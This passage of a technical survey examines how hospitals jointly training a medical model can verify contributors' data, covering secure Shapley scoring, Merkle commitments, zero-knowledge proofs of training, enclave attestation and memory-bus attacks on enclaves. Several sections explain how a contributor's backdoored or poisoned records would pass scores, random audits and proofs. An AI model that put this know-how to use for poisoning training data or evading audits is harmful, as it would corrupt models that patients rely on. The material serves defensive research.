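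Their alternative is to compute the score under MPC, so that neither side sees the other's data. The MPC protocol detects parties who depart from it and checks the seller's input against a hash, so the seller can't submit one dataset for scoring and sell another. When there are several sellers, it divides the credit by nearest-neighbour Shapley values.

Peng and colleagues assume that the buyer's model is public, whereas *SecDVA* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) keeps it secret along with the data. It estimates how training on the seller's data would change the model's weights, and how closely the direction of that change matches the change from training on the buyer's test data. This avoids full training under MPC. The buyer and the seller do the computation, and a third party, such as the trading platform, supplies random numbers in advance. The third party must follow the protocol and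 not collude with either side.

Wang, Yang and colleagues write that SecDVA can assess a batch of data on a large transformer in about two hours, but their benchmark used ViT-Tiny, the smallest of the paper's four image models, and the experiments covered only its last attention layer. The main step took 8,572 seconds and 6,674 gigabytes of communication. Sending that much data takes about an hour and a half over the test's ten-gigabit-per-second connection, and would take about 15 hours over a one-gigabit line between two hospitals.

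Computing the scores in an enclave would be much faster than using MPC. Wang, Yang and colleagues prefer MPC because enclaves require special hardware and trust in its manufacturer, and because researchers keep finding side-channel and physical attacks on them. Hospitals that already rely on an enclave for training would add little risk by computing scores there too. *PrivaDE* (2025) points out that Shapley-based methods ordinarily need a trusted party to train on all the subsets, and an attested program could do this instead.

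*ZK-Value* (2026) describes a marketplace whose operator computes the scores and proves that they match the datasets to which the sellers and the buyer committed. It approximates nearest-neighbour Shapley values by sorting similar records into buckets. On 12 datasets, it came within 0.033 of the exact method on a quality measure where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The proof hides the data from outsiders, but the operator must see the data to produce it.

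### Cheating after training

Computing scores after training requires the original data again, which gives contributors a chance to change it. *Data Overvaluation Attack and Truthful Data Valuation in Federated Learning* (2025) describes how participants can misreport their data when the coordinator retrains models on subsets to compute Shapley values. In the example with A and B, the joint model is finished, so its accuracy of 80 is fixed. When the coordinator asks A to train a model alone, A secretly adds purchased records and reaches 76 instead of 70. A's score rises from 17 to 20, and B's falls from 13 to 10.

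*Holding Secrets Accountable* (Lycklama, Viand and colleagues, 2024) presents Arc, a system that would catch this substitution. During training, Arc issues a short cryptographic receipt that ties the model to its training data. When the parties later run an agreed audit under MPC, the protocol checks their inputs against the receipt. Alternatively, an enclave could keep the encrypted records and compute the scores itself, without further input from the contributors.

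The party that trains the model can cheat too. Influence functions estimate each record's leave-one-out value from the finished model, without retraining. *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated* (2024) examines attacks in which a malicious party changes the model slightly to raise the scores of chosen records, and so the payment for them. With an attested training program, nobody could make such a change unnoticed.

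### What a score reveals

MPC and enclaves hide everything except the score, but the score depends on the other contributors' data. *Threshold KNN-Shapley* (2023) identifies this as a privacy risk of nearest-neighbour scores and proposes a variant meant to reduce it. With K = 1, Hospital 7's record scores 1 for a test patient if it is the closest match and the only record with the correct label. If another hospital holds an identical record, each scores 1/2 instead, and Hospital 7 learns that the patient in its record has been treated elsewhere.

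The program can reduce this risk by publishing only one rounded total per hospital, but totals still reveal large overlaps. If A expected a score of about 17 and got 9, it would suspect that another contributor holds much the same data.

In a sale, the buyer also chooses what the score measures, and could submit a test set that contains only one patient's record. A high score would then suggest that the seller's data include that patient. Lycklama, Viand and colleagues warn that an audit's output can leak information, and say that parties should consider this when choosing which functions to permit. The hospitals would need to set a minimum size for test sets and limit the number of scores, as they do for data checks.

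### Differences between training runs

Two training runs on the same data produce different models because the starting weights and the order of the records are random. If this randomness moves every measured accuracy in the example with A and B by about one point, A's Shapley value moves by about 0.9 and its leave-one-out value by about 1.4. The change in the Shapley value is nearly as large as what A could gain by secretly copying its data.

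In Burnat and Davidson's simulations, leave-one-out payments after a false-name attack varied so much that the standard error was about as large as the average, even over 50 runs. The Shapley payments had standard errors of only 2% to 3% of the honest payment. Wang, Mittal and colleagues nevertheless describe Shapley values computed by retraining as highly unstable. Their own method produces one definite result for each training run. It measures how the records affected the model the hospitals actually receive, but a second run could divide the credit differently.

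Scores that take little computation can also be systematically wrong. Wang, Yang and colleagues compared several methods, without encryption, on images whose style or categories differed from the buyer's. They measured the correlation between each score and a reference value, where 1 is perfect agreement and a negative number means that better data tend to get worse scores. The correlations for In-Run Data Shapley ranged from −0.61 to 0.90 over 18 comparisons and were negative in three. Those for SecDVA ranged from 0.83 to 0.97. But the reference value was itself an estimate, a measure of distance between tasks that the researchers had adapted, so these figures do not show how much accuracy each dataset would have added.

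### Who chooses the test

Suppose A's data raise accuracy on older patients from 50% to 80% and do nothing for younger ones, and B's data do the same for younger patients only. If half of the test patients are older, A and B each score 15 points. If 80% are older, A scores 24 and B scores 6, though their data and the model are unchanged. Whoever supplies the test set therefore has great power over the scores, as with the reference set for data checks.

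Shapley payments also depend on how the performance measure U is defined. *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable* (2025) recalculated them under different reasonable definitions, and payments for most data points changed considerably. A party that sets the definition can therefore favour chosen contributors.

Protecting the test patients' privacy can distort the scores too. In *Validation-Induced Shapley Shifts*, Shen, Yang and Liu (2026) added random noise to the test records but not to the training data. Nearest-neighbour Shapley values moved towards zero, and fewer training records had a positive value. The noise changes which training records are closest to a test patient, which makes helpful records harder to tell from harmful ones. Payments based on such scores would differ less between good and bad contributors. Shen and colleagues propose a correction, but it needs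 the scores from the noise-free test set.

A contributor who knows the test set can also select or duplicate records that improve the model's results on those patients. An enclave can keep the test set secret from the contributors, except any who supplied it.

### Rare patients and hidden triggers

An ordinary accuracy score gives little credit for rare diseases. If 80 of 10,000 test patients have a rare disease, a specialist hospital that teaches the model to recognise all of them adds at most 0.8 percentage points. The hospitals can correct this by agreeing in advance to count each of these patients ten times, which raises the possible gain to about 7.5 points, but they would need to know beforehand which diseases matter.

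Unusual patients can lower a hospital's score. Ghorbani and Zou scored 22 British health centres by their contribution to a model that predicts colon cancer, and the Nottingham centre got a clearly negative value. Age was the strongest predictor of the disease in the general population, but the Nottingham patients who were later diagnosed did not differ significantly in age from those who were not. Ghorbani and Zou suggest that this difference explains the negative score. A rule that rejects contributors with negative scores would have excluded the centre, although they did not show that its records were wrong.

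Random labelling errors are easier for these methods to catch. Ghorbani and Zou inspected records in three datasets, starting with the lowest Shapley values, and found the mislabelled ones early. Leave-one-out did little better than random inspection on two of the three. In Burnat and Davidson's simulation, a contributor with mislabelled data got 0.57 times the Shapley payment it would have received had it been honest. Neither study included a backdoor. Wang, Yang and colleagues list poisoned data among the ways to inflate a score, but did not test any.

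Under this formula, a backdoored dataset would probably score well, because the score depends only on U and a backdoor hardly changes accuracy on an ordinary test set. If Hospital 7 hides 250 poisoned records among 99,750 good ones, it earns almost full credit for the good ones.

Scores for single records may do better. A diseased scan with a small trigger mark and the label "healthy" still resembles correctly labelled diseased scans, so a nearest-neighbour method would probably give it a low value, like the mislabelled record in the earlier example. The method would not catch poisoned records with correct labels, and it could also give rare cases low values. To give a backdoor a negative score directly, the hospitals would have to put the trigger into the test set, which they could do only after discovering it. The same scores could then help to assign blame.

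## Dataset commitments and zero-knowledge proofs of training

If someone discovers a backdoor months after training, Hospital 7 could deny responsibility and claim that a clean dataset was the one it supplied. A dataset commitment, a short value published before training, prevents this by fixing the dataset's contents without revealing them. A trainer can use cryptographic proofs to show that a model was trained on the committed data.

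### Building a Merkle tree

The simplest commitment is a hash of the whole dataset, but an auditor who wanted to check one record against it would need all the others too. A Merkle tree lets Hospital 7 reveal records one at a time. With four records, x₁ to x₄, it works as follows:

1. The hospital draws a random number rᵢ for each record and computes hᵢ = H(rᵢ ∥ xᵢ).
2. It hashes the results in pairs, which gives h₁₂ = H(h₁ ∥ h₂) and h₃₄ = H(h₃ ∥ h₄).
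3. It hashes these two together and publishes the result, R = H(h₁₂ ∥ h₃₄), called the root.

To open record 3, the hospital sends the auditor x₃, r₃, and the path, h₄ and h₁₂. The auditor computes h₃ from the record, combines it with h₄ to get h₃₄, combines that with h₁₂, and compares the result with R. If the hospital had altered the record, the two would not match.

Each doubling of the dataset adds one hash to the path. A tree of 2²⁰ (1,048,576) records, slightly more than the hospitals' whole pool, has a path of 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes per hash.

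The random numbers protect the neighbouring records, just as they protect a hashed name. When Hospital 7 opens record 3, the auditor also receives h₄. If h₄ were computed without r₄, an auditor who knew everything in record 4 except the diagnosis could hash the record once with "diseased" and once with "healthy" and see which result equals h₄.

### Opening records at random

An auditor can use the tree to inspect a random sample of a dataset. If a share f of the records is poisoned and the auditor opens n of them, the chance of opening at least one poisoned record is about

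1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 250 records in a pool of a million are poisoned, the poisoned fraction f is 0.00025. Opening 1,000 records gives about a 22% chance of finding at least one poisoned record, and a 95% chance requires about 12,000 openings.

These figures assume that the auditor recognises every poisoned record it opens. A doctor might notice a scan full of tumours labelled "healthy", but not a correctly labelled scan with a faint trigger. If the auditor recognises only half of the poisoned records, the number of records it must open for a 95% chance of detection doubles to about 24,000. The auditor also sees the private data of every patient whose record it opens.

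Random opening works much better against faults that affect many records. Suppose Hospital 7 invented 80,000 of its 100,000 patients, and the auditor opens ten random records and asks to see the patients' files. The chance that all ten patients are real is about one in ten million. If a faulty export script instead mislabelled 5,000 records, an auditor who opens 60 will find at least one of them 95% of the time.

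The auditor has to choose the records after the hospital has published the root, and the hospital must not be able to predict the choice. If the choice were instead calculated from the root itself, without an auditor, Hospital 7 could change one record's random number, recompute the few hashes on that record's path, and see which records the new root selects. Even if an audit catches the poison 95% of the time, one root in 20 selects no poisoned record, so the hospital would find such a root after about 20 attempts.

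### What a proof of training states

A commitment does not show that anyone trained a model on the committed data. A trainer could commit to one dataset and use another. A zero-knowledge proof of training rules this out. Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues (2026), in *ZKBoost*, define it with two commitments, C_D to the dataset D and C_M to the model M. The commitments and the training algorithm are public. The dataset, the model and the random numbers ρ and r used in the commitments are secret. The prover shows that it knows secrets for which

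C_D = Com(D; ρ), C_M = Com(M; r) and M = Train(D)

A prover who lacks such a dataset and model has a negligible chance of passing the check, and the verifier learns nothing else about either.

The prover has to read the data to produce the proof. A company that trains on its own records can do this, but none of the ten hospitals may see the whole pool. A program in the enclave could produce the proof, or each hospital could prove something about its own records. The second option would be useful when the hospitals train separately, as in federated learning or SafeNet's voting scheme. A hospital that must prove that its update came from its committed records can poison training only through its data, like a contributor to an enclave.

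### Why long training is costly to prove

Proof systems work with equations between whole numbers modulo a large prime. The prover rounds every value in the computation to a fixed number of digits, commits to the intermediate results, and shows that they satisfy the equations. Additions and multiplications translate directly into equations, but comparisons, divisions and exponentials need extra equations or table lookups.

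For every training step, the prover must prove that it correctly computed the model's answers (the forward pass), the gradient (the backward pass) and the weight update, so the work grows with the length of training.

The Kaizen system (Abbaszadeh and colleagues, 2024) proves that a committed neural network resulted from gradient descent on a committed dataset. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a proving time of 882 seconds per step for VGG-11, an image network with about ten million weights. At that rate, a run of 10,000 steps would take 102 days to prove. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a step-by-step proof of training VGG-11 for 150 passes through the data would take 118,671 hours, or about 13 and a half years.

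### Proofs that cover training

ZKBoost reduces the computation needed by checking the finished model instead of repeating the training. It applies to XGBoost, a popular method for tabular data such as patients' measurements. XGBoost builds a series of small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. Training searches for the best question to ask at each branching point, but a prover who already has the trees can skip this search. The prover shows which leaf of each tree every record reaches, adds up the records' gradients from the leaves to the root, and shows that no other question would have scored higher. The checks on different trees can run in parallel.

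Comparing two scores in a proof is difficult because the arithmetic is modular. Suppose a system works modulo 101, writes numbers with seven binary digits, and treats a number as negative if its first digit is 1. The number 5 is written 0000101, which is positive. But 106 equals 5 modulo 101 and is written 1101010, so a dishonest prover could pass off 5 as negative and make a worse question seem better. Melissaris and colleagues found gaps of this kind in earlier proof systems for machine learning. They use a prime of the form 2ⁿ − 1, such as 127 for seven digits. Then only zero can be written in two ways, 0000000 and 1111111, and one further check excludes the second.

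In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025) claim to prove every step of fine-tuning a language model. They use LoRA, which freezes the model's weights and trains small extra matrices beside them. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, LoRA at rank 8 (rank sets the size of the extra matrices) trains 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The prover therefore has far fewer updates to prove, although the frozen weights still take part in the calculation.

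Before training, the trainer publishes the root of a Merkle tree of the records, a hash of the starting model and a hash of the training settings. For each step, it proves that the batch came from the committed records and that the gradient and update followed the settings, within stated tolerances for rounding. Each proof contains hashes of the model before and after the step, so the trainer cannot skip or reorder steps. The trainer then combines the proofs in pairs until one remains. The trainer can choose batches from a public seed, which lets the verifier recompute the choice, or keep the choice secret and prove only that the records are in the tree.

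In Akgül and colleagues' formula, each leaf of the tree is a hash of the input, the label and a few details such as the source, with no random number. When batches are public, the trainer reveals the paths of the chosen records, so an outsider could test guesses about short or predictable records. Hospitals would need to include a random number in each hash to prevent this.

### Proofs that do not cover training

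*ZKPROV* (Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday, 2025) is meant to show that a language model's answer came from a model trained on an approved dataset, without proving any training step. An authority, such as a health institution, signs a description of the dataset that includes its root. The model's provider then proves four things:

- The authority's signature on the committed description is valid.
- For each layer of the model, the provider has correctly multiplied the committed weight changes by a list of numbers derived from secret values linked to the signed description.
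- The weight changes equal the fine-tuned weights minus the original ones.
- A hash links the proof to the user's question and the model's answer.

All four statements can be true even if the weight changes came from different data. A provider could train on unapproved records, compute the products from the resulting weights, and attach them to the signed description of an approved dataset. Namazi and colleagues say their method guarantees that the model was exposed to the approved data, but their formal soundness test counts only one kind of forgery, a proof that uses a description the authority never signed. The proof also does not show that the committed model produced the answer.

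Liang and colleagues describe their own system, zkLLMPoT, as a proof of training, but they state clearly that it does not cover the training steps. The auditor first chooses a loss function and the range of acceptable results. The trainer commits to the weights, and only then does the auditor choose the test texts. The trainer proves the equation

v = L(f(S))

where f is the model with the committed weights, S the auditor's texts, L the loss function and v the result. The order prevents the trainer from adapting the model to the test. The proof therefore establishes how well a fixed model performs, whatever data produced it.

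Such a test could reveal a backdoor only if the auditor's texts contained the trigger. The test can also leak private data, even though the weights stay hidden. Liang and colleagues list the loss on a single text as one possible result. If Hospital 7 could act as the auditor, it could use that loss for the membership attack described earlier and would receive a proof that the loss was correct.

### Size, time and reliability of the figures

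| System | Training steps proved | Model | Proving time | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | All | VGG-11, 10.1 million weights | 882 seconds per step | 1.63 MB |
| ZKBoost | All, by checking the result | 100 trees of depth 5 | 19–53 minutes in total | No separate proof; 52–154 GB of messages |
| Verifiable Fine-Tuning | All (LoRA only) | Base model not named | 16.8 seconds per step at rank 8, 31.2 at rank 16 | 4.1–5.7 MB |
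| ZKPROV | None | Llama-3.1-8B, about 8 billion weights | 0.8–1.5 seconds, or 122 seconds | Not reported |
| zkLLMPoT | None | 1.1–1.5 billion weights | 41–59 seconds | 17–20 MiB |

ZKBoost comes closest to something the hospitals could use. The largest test in the table had about 40,000 training records with 54 features each and took 53 minutes, or 93 minutes over a slower network connection. Rounding the numbers changed the model's accuracy by at most one percentage point. The proving time grew in proportion to the number of trees but depended little on the number of records, so a dataset of 100,000 patients may be feasible. However, the prover and the verifier have to exchange messages throughout, so Hospital 7 could not give the other nine a single proof and would have to repeat the process with each of them.

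The figures for Verifiable Fine-Tuning are difficult to reconcile with those of the other systems. Akgül and colleagues used batches of 64 texts with up to 2,048 tokens each, or up to 256 times the 512 tokens in zkLLMPoT's tests. Their proofs also cover the backward pass and the update. Yet they report a shorter proving time for a whole step on four graphics processors than Liang and colleagues report for one forward pass on a single processor. A very small base model might explain the difference, but Akgül and colleagues name neither the model nor the proof system. At the reported speed, proving 10,000 steps at rank 8 would take about two days.

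Akgül and colleagues also simulated federated training in which the coordinator checked proofs for a sample of the steps. With 200 participants, checking 10% of the steps detected tampering within two rounds more than 99% of the time. This rate can apply only to participants who cheat often, because the same checks would catch a participant who cheats in one step per round only 19% of the time within two rounds.

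The times reported for ZKPROV are inconsistent. Namazi and colleagues report 0.84, 1.13 and 1.45 seconds for 8, 16 and 32 layers, and identical times for one, two and three datasets with eight layers, but they give 122 seconds in a comparison with other systems. They also describe a test with 800,000 parameters per dataset, about a ten-thousandth of the weights in the full model.

Liang and colleagues estimated proof times by measuring the main operations separately on artificial numbers and adding up the times according to each model's size. They did not time a complete proof. Their estimate for a model with 13 billion weights is 131 seconds. The trainer also has to commit to the weights once, which takes between two and four minutes for the smaller models. Because the proof covers a single evaluation, these times would not depend on how long the model was trained.

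### Proofs about what the data contain

Hospital 7 can also prove facts about its committed records without opening them. Suppose the agreement says that between 28,000 and 32,000 of its 100,000 patients should be diseased. The hospital commits to a number yᵢ for each label, 1 for "diseased" and 0 for "healthy", and proves that

28,000 ≤ Σ yᵢ ≤ 32,000

The contributor also has to prove that every label yᵢ is 0 or 1, by showing that yᵢ(yᵢ − 1) = 0 for each record. Otherwise it could hide 5,000 extra diseased patients by giving one record the label −5,000. ZKBoost checks that all labels are 0 or 1.

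Akgül and colleagues prove limits on how often training uses each kind of record. Let eₜ be a list with a 1 for every record in the batch at step t and a 0 for every other record. The matrix M has a row for each category and a column for each record, with a 1 where the record belongs to the category. The trainer proves that

Σ M eₜ ≤ γ

where the sum runs over the steps of one pass through the data and γ lists the limits. In their experiment, γ allowed at most 600 medical texts and 900 financial ones per pass. The verifier learns that training respected the limits but not which texts it used. Similar proofs could show that a model used only data from approved sources, or that it excluded a published list of bad records.

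The categories come from metadata that the contributor attached to the records, so a medical text tagged "general" would not count towards the limit. As with the tests in HOLMES, totals also reveal little about individual labels. Hospital 7 could mark 250 diseased patients as healthy and 250 healthy ones as diseased without changing the total number marked as diseased.

### Checking a training record without zero-knowledge proofs

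Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed an approach that needs less computation in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023). They call any protocol that lets a trainer convince a verifier which data produced a model a Proof-of-Training-Data. In their version, the trainer gives the verifier the data, the settings and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. The verifier can repeat parts of the training and compare the results with the checkpoints.

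Two further measures make forgery harder. The trainer commits to a random seed before training, so it cannot pick a convenient one afterwards. The verifier also checks for temporary memorisation of records the model has just seen. If the trainer claims to have used a batch shortly before a checkpoint, the checkpoint should show signs of having memorised it. Choi and colleagues report that their tests caught a wide variety of attacks.

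This takes far less computation than proving every multiplication, and it works with ordinary training of large models. But the verifier sees the data, so the ten hospitals would have to run it in an enclave. The verifier could also miss a small secret addition. If a trainer slips 250 extra records into one of 100 segments of training and the verifier reruns five of the segments, it has a 5% chance of rerunning the one with the extra records. Melissaris and colleagues note that ordinary computer arithmetic gives slightly different results on different hardware, so the verifier also has to tolerate small discrepancies, which could hide the effect of a few records.

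### Poisoned data with valid proofs

Like attestation and signed manifests, all these methods accept a dataset that its owner poisoned beforehand. If Hospital 7 plants a backdoor in 250 scans and then builds its Merkle tree, the poisoned records have valid paths. If it trains its own model on its records, it can truthfully prove that the model came from the committed dataset and that the share of diseased patients lies within the agreed limits. A complete proof of training also guarantees that the training included the poisoned records.

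Researchers who design such proofs generally exclude this case. Tan and colleagues assume that the dataset is authenticated, and place attacks in which the provider "can freely choose or forge the committed dataset" outside their threat model. They say earlier work on proofs of training makes the same assumption. ZKPROV assumes that the authority that signs the datasets is honest, but in joint training among ten hospitals, that authority might be one of the contributors, such as Hospital 7.

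The assumption matters for Tan and colleagues because their method is meant to reveal bad models, including backdoored ones. It relies on sharpness, which measures how far the loss on the training data can rise when the weights change slightly:

sharpness = max [L(w + e) − L(w)]

Here w is the weights, L is the loss, and e is any change to the weights up to a fixed length. The paper's version changes the weights several times in a row, using a small random batch each time, and records the sharpness after each change. Sharpness tends to stay stable in models that generalise well and to fluctuate in overfitted and backdoored models. In the paper's tests, this method detected bad models that test accuracy and ordinary sharpness missed. A zero-knowledge proof of the result took 89 minutes for VGG-11, about 1/80,000 of the estimated time for proving every training step.

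But the prover measures the loss on the committed dataset. If Hospital 7 has poisoned that dataset, the verifier learns how stable the model is on poisoned data, and the experiments do not show whether that would reveal the backdoor. Tan and colleagues suggest external authentication, trusted sources or additional proofs to ensure that the data are genuine. Signatures from scanners and doctors could provide some of this assurance, within the limits described earlier.

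After committing to its dataset, Hospital 7 can refuse to open its records, but it cannot replace the 250 poisoned ones with clean ones. Arc, the auditing system described earlier, relies on commitments in the same way.

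## Hardware attestation of which data trained the model

An enclave can link a dataset to a model with far less computation than a zero-knowledge proof needs. The program that trains the model also hashes the data, the training settings and the finished weights, and the processor signs these hashes together. Anyone who trusts the processor's maker can then check which dataset produced the model without seeing the data.

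### What the processor signs

An attestation report has a small field that the program in the enclave can fill as it likes. When a hospital releases its decryption key, this field holds the hash of a new public key. Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024), in *Laminator*, used it to record a training run. In simplified form, the signed record is

σ = Sign(μ, H(D), H(A), H(T), H(M))

where μ is the measurement of the program, D the dataset, A the description of the model's architecture, T the training settings and M the trained model. If the cloud operator swapped H(D) for the hash of another dataset, the signature would no longer match. The processor supplies μ itself, so a different program cannot produce a record under the agreed program's measurement.

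The program has to hash the same bytes it trains on. If it hashed a file on disk and later read the file again for training, the operator could replace the file in between. Laminator hashes each file while reading it into protected memory and trains only on that copy.

The verifier also needs to know what each measured program does. Laminator's verifier keeps a list of trusted measurements and the kind of statement each program may issue, so a program allowed only to report a model's accuracy cannot issue a training record.

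Laminator runs on Intel's SGX without a graphics processor and was tested on models with up to 14.7 million weights. Duddu and colleagues describe the extra time for hashing and signing as negligible for a program that already runs in an enclave, except for single predictions, where hashing the model can take longer than the prediction.

### Datasets too large for protected memory

The hospitals' million scans may not fit into an enclave's memory. Large training sets usually stay on an ordinary disk, and the program fetches records in random order. The machine's operator could alter a record between two reads.

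Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, solve this by hashing every record as it arrives. An ordinary running hash would come out differently for every random order, so they use a multiset hash, which depends on the records read and how often, but not on their order:

MSH = Π H(dᵢ ∥ i) mod q

The product runs over all the reads, dᵢ is the record that arrived when the program asked for number i, and q is a large prime. Suppose q is 101 and three records have the hash values 12, 30 and 7. Their product is 2,520, which leaves a remainder of 96 when divided by 101, whatever order the records arrive in. The number i is part of each hash so that the operator cannot return record 5 when the program asks for record 9.

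A multiset hash differs from an ordinary hash of the same data, so if Hospital 7 published an ordinary hash before training, the verifier could not match it against the multiset hash. PAL\*M therefore includes a program that computes both hashes from one dataset and has the processor sign the pair.

PAL\*M runs in a virtual machine under Intel's TDX and uses an Nvidia H100 for the heavy computation. The signed record includes the H100's attestation, so a verifier can tell that the graphics processor was genuine and in its confidential mode. Hashing takes about 2.4 milliseconds per data record, so one pass through a million records of similar size would take one processor core about 40 minutes.

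That extra time is small compared with the time needed to train a large model. Training GPT-2 on a collection of novels took 425 minutes instead of 401. When the data fitted into protected memory, so that the program could hash them once, the extra time was about three seconds. Simple operations on data left on disk slow down much more. Computing how an attribute is distributed across the same collection took 577 minutes instead of 332, an increase of 74%. Chantasantitam and colleagues report a 42.5% overhead because they divide the extra time by the new total. However, the hospitals would need to compute such statistics only once for each dataset.

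### From cleaning to release

A joint model is made in several steps, and each signed record covers one of them. Suppose one program cleans Hospital 7's dataset D₇ to produce C₇, another trains the model M on the ten cleaned datasets, and a third compresses M into M′ for use in clinics. Each program issues a record with the hashes of its inputs and outputs. A hospital that receives M′ hashes the file, looks for the record that lists this hash as an output, and follows matching hashes through the earlier records to H(D₇), the hash of D₇. It can then compare H(D₇) with the value that Hospital 7 published beforehand.

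If the cleaning has no record, nothing connects C₇ to D₇, and somebody may have skipped the duplicate test or added 250 poisoned records after it. If the training has no record, the hospitals know that clean data existed but not that the model was trained on it. If the operator compresses the model outside an enclave, no record contains the hash of M′, so the hospitals cannot distinguish a compressed model from one that the operator trained further on poisoned data.

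*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) builds a chain of this kind for a model's whole life, from data preparation to deployment. Each record also contains the hashes of the records for its inputs. Atlas stores the records in an append-only log, whose Merkle tree exposes any later change. In preliminary tests on Intel's TDX, fine-tuning took less than 8% longer. The prototype does not protect the graphics processor, where most of a large model's training usually happens. It also hashes whole files, and Chantasantitam and colleagues point out that if the program reads a file piece by piece during training, the operator could alter the file after it is hashed.

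In federated learning, the steps take place on many machines, so the chain becomes a graph. *VerifiableFL* (Guo, Vaswani and colleagues, 2024) runs each task in its own protected virtual machine. One machine trains on a contributor's data, another adds noise to the update, and others average the updates and prepare the next version of the model. An auditor links two signed records when the output hash in one matches an input hash in the other.

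Hashes reveal some kinds of cheating. If Hospital 7 alters its update on the way to the averaging program, the altered file's hash won't match any program's output. If it changes its dataset between rounds, the dataset's hash changes too. Skipping the noise is harder to notice, because every signature is valid and every hash matches. The only sign is that the graph has no noise step between training and averaging, so the auditor has to know that there should be one.

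A record proves that the code turned these inputs into this output at least once. Hospital 7 could train on its own data 20 times with different random seeds and submit whichever update suited it best, along with that update's genuine record. To prevent this, the hospitals would have to fix the seeds in advance and include them in the training settings.

VerifiableFL added less than 10% to the training time of models with up to 137 million weights. For LeNet, a tiny image network, the overhead was 29%, because the network trains so quickly that traffic between virtual machines takes up much of the total time.

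### Facts about data that nobody can see

The same method can certify facts about a dataset. A program in the enclave computes a statistic, and the processor signs it together with H(D). Duddu and colleagues list the ratio of women to men, combinations of several attributes, and the share of each label within a subgroup. For example, a program could report that Hospital 7 supplied 100,000 records, that 30,000 of them are labeled "diseased", and that 12 failed the duplicate test. Because the report contains H(D), the other hospitals can confirm that the same dataset went into training.

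A record can also show that an agreed check ran. Guo and colleagues had a small classifier search each contributor's text for abusive language and remove what it found. This took 257 seconds per contributor, about 2% of the time for training GPT-2. An auditor can confirm that training used the cleaned text by comparing the hash of the cleaned text with the hash of the training text, without reading either text. The record is not evidence that the check was good, since a filter for abusive language would miss a backdoor that contains none. Similarly, a signed count of labels includes any false labels.

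Exact statistics can expose individuals. If Hospital 7 reports 30,000 diseased patients, then adds one patient and reports 30,001, anyone who knows who was added learns that this patient has the disease. PAL\*M signs a plain hash of the distribution it computes, so to keep a small statistic secret, a hospital would have to add a random number before hashing, as with names and scans.

### What a start-up measurement misses

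The processor measures software when it loads, but does not monitor what the software does afterwards. The PAL\*M team took up this problem in a later system, EVOLVE. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) note in *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* that widely used machine-learning libraries, including PyTorch and TensorFlow, have had flaws that attackers can exploit while the libraries are running. So has software that loads Python's pickle files, a common format for data and models.

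A contributor is well placed to exploit such a flaw, because the enclave has to open the contributor's files. Suppose Hospital 7 sends a file that causes the loading software to run instructions hidden in the file. Those instructions could change the number of duplicates from 90,000 to 0, or replace the model's weights just before the program hashes them. The start-up measurement would still be correct, and the processor would sign the false values.

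The measurement can mislead even without a break-in, because it covers everything in the virtual machine. If the machine contains both the agreed training program and an older version without the duplicate test, the measurement does not show which one produced the model.

EVOLVE adds a monitor to the firmware, the software that starts the virtual machine. When developers compile the machine-learning program, a modified compiler sends most of its memory writes through the monitor, along with calls to addresses that the program works out as it runs. The monitor notes which operation the user has requested and allows only that operation's code to write to the area reserved for the output. It keeps four flags, which record whether:

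- the requested operation started;
- it finished;
- all the writes to protected areas were permitted;
- all the calls were permitted.

The processor signs the flags together with the input and output, and the verifier rejects the result unless all four are set.

The flags show which code wrote the output, but not whether the output is right. If a malicious file corrupts the training program's calculation and the program writes the wrong answer in the permitted place, the flags would presumably stay set.

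Chantasantitam and colleagues tested EVOLVE only on predictions. Monitoring made the average request take 1.07 times as long for decision trees and 2.13 times as long for small neural networks, though the largest delay was under two milliseconds. Training would be much harder to monitor. A monitored write takes about half a microsecond, so a training step that wrote ten million weights one at a time would take about five seconds longer. EVOLVE cannot monitor writes made on a graphics processor, and the program has to run without an ordinary operating system.

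| System | Contents of the signed record | Hardware tested | Extra time | Assumption about the software inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laminator | Hashes of data, settings and weights; statistics; accuracy | Intel SGX | Negligible, according to its designers | The measured program and its libraries have no exploitable flaw |
| Atlas | Hashes of each step's inputs and outputs, and of earlier records | Intel TDX | Under 8% (preliminary) | The training software and the component that records its steps work correctly |
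| VerifiableFL | Hashes of each task's inputs, code and outputs | AMD SEV-SNP, Nvidia H100 | Under 10%, or 29% for a tiny model | Each task's code has no exploitable flaw, but memory may leak |
| PAL\*M | Hashes of data, settings and weights; graphics processor's attestation | Intel TDX, Nvidia H100 | About 6% for training, up to 74% for dataset statistics | The whole virtual machine stays intact after start-up |
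| EVOLVE | Input, output and four flags | Intel TDX | 7% for decision trees, 113% for small neural networks | The machine-learning program may have flaws, but the monitor, firmware and compiler do not |

### Stolen attestation keys

All these records depend on a signing key that never leaves genuine hardware, because someone who copies the key can sign any report on any computer.

*TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two attacks from 2025, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, in which the attacker places a device called an interposer between a server's memory modules and their slots. Enclaves encrypt what they store in main memory, but current processors always produce the same ciphertext for the same data at the same address. In TEE.fail, the attacker records the encrypted traffic and looks for ciphertexts that reappear at the same address, which show that an earlier value has returned. Many such repetitions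 during a calculation with a secret key can reveal the key. Battering RAM makes several addresses lead to the same physical memory, which gives the attacker another way to reach an enclave's data.

Leaks of this kind put signing keys at risk. Intel's processors keep the key that signs attestation reports in the memory of a special enclave, and Guo and colleagues warn that an attacker who extracted it could forge attestations. A third attack from 2025, WireTap, broke the server version of SGX through the memory bus (cited in *Proof of Cloud*, 2025).

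Processor makers generally exclude physical attacks from the protection they promise. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, cite AMD's white paper on SEV-SNP for this, and Atlas, PAL\*M and EVOLVE exclude these attacks too. *TEE Anchor* argues that a fix would require new memory-encryption hardware, and that waiting for it is unrealistic. The version of SGX for personal computers varied the encryption with every write, but it has been discontinued, partly because of the slowdown.

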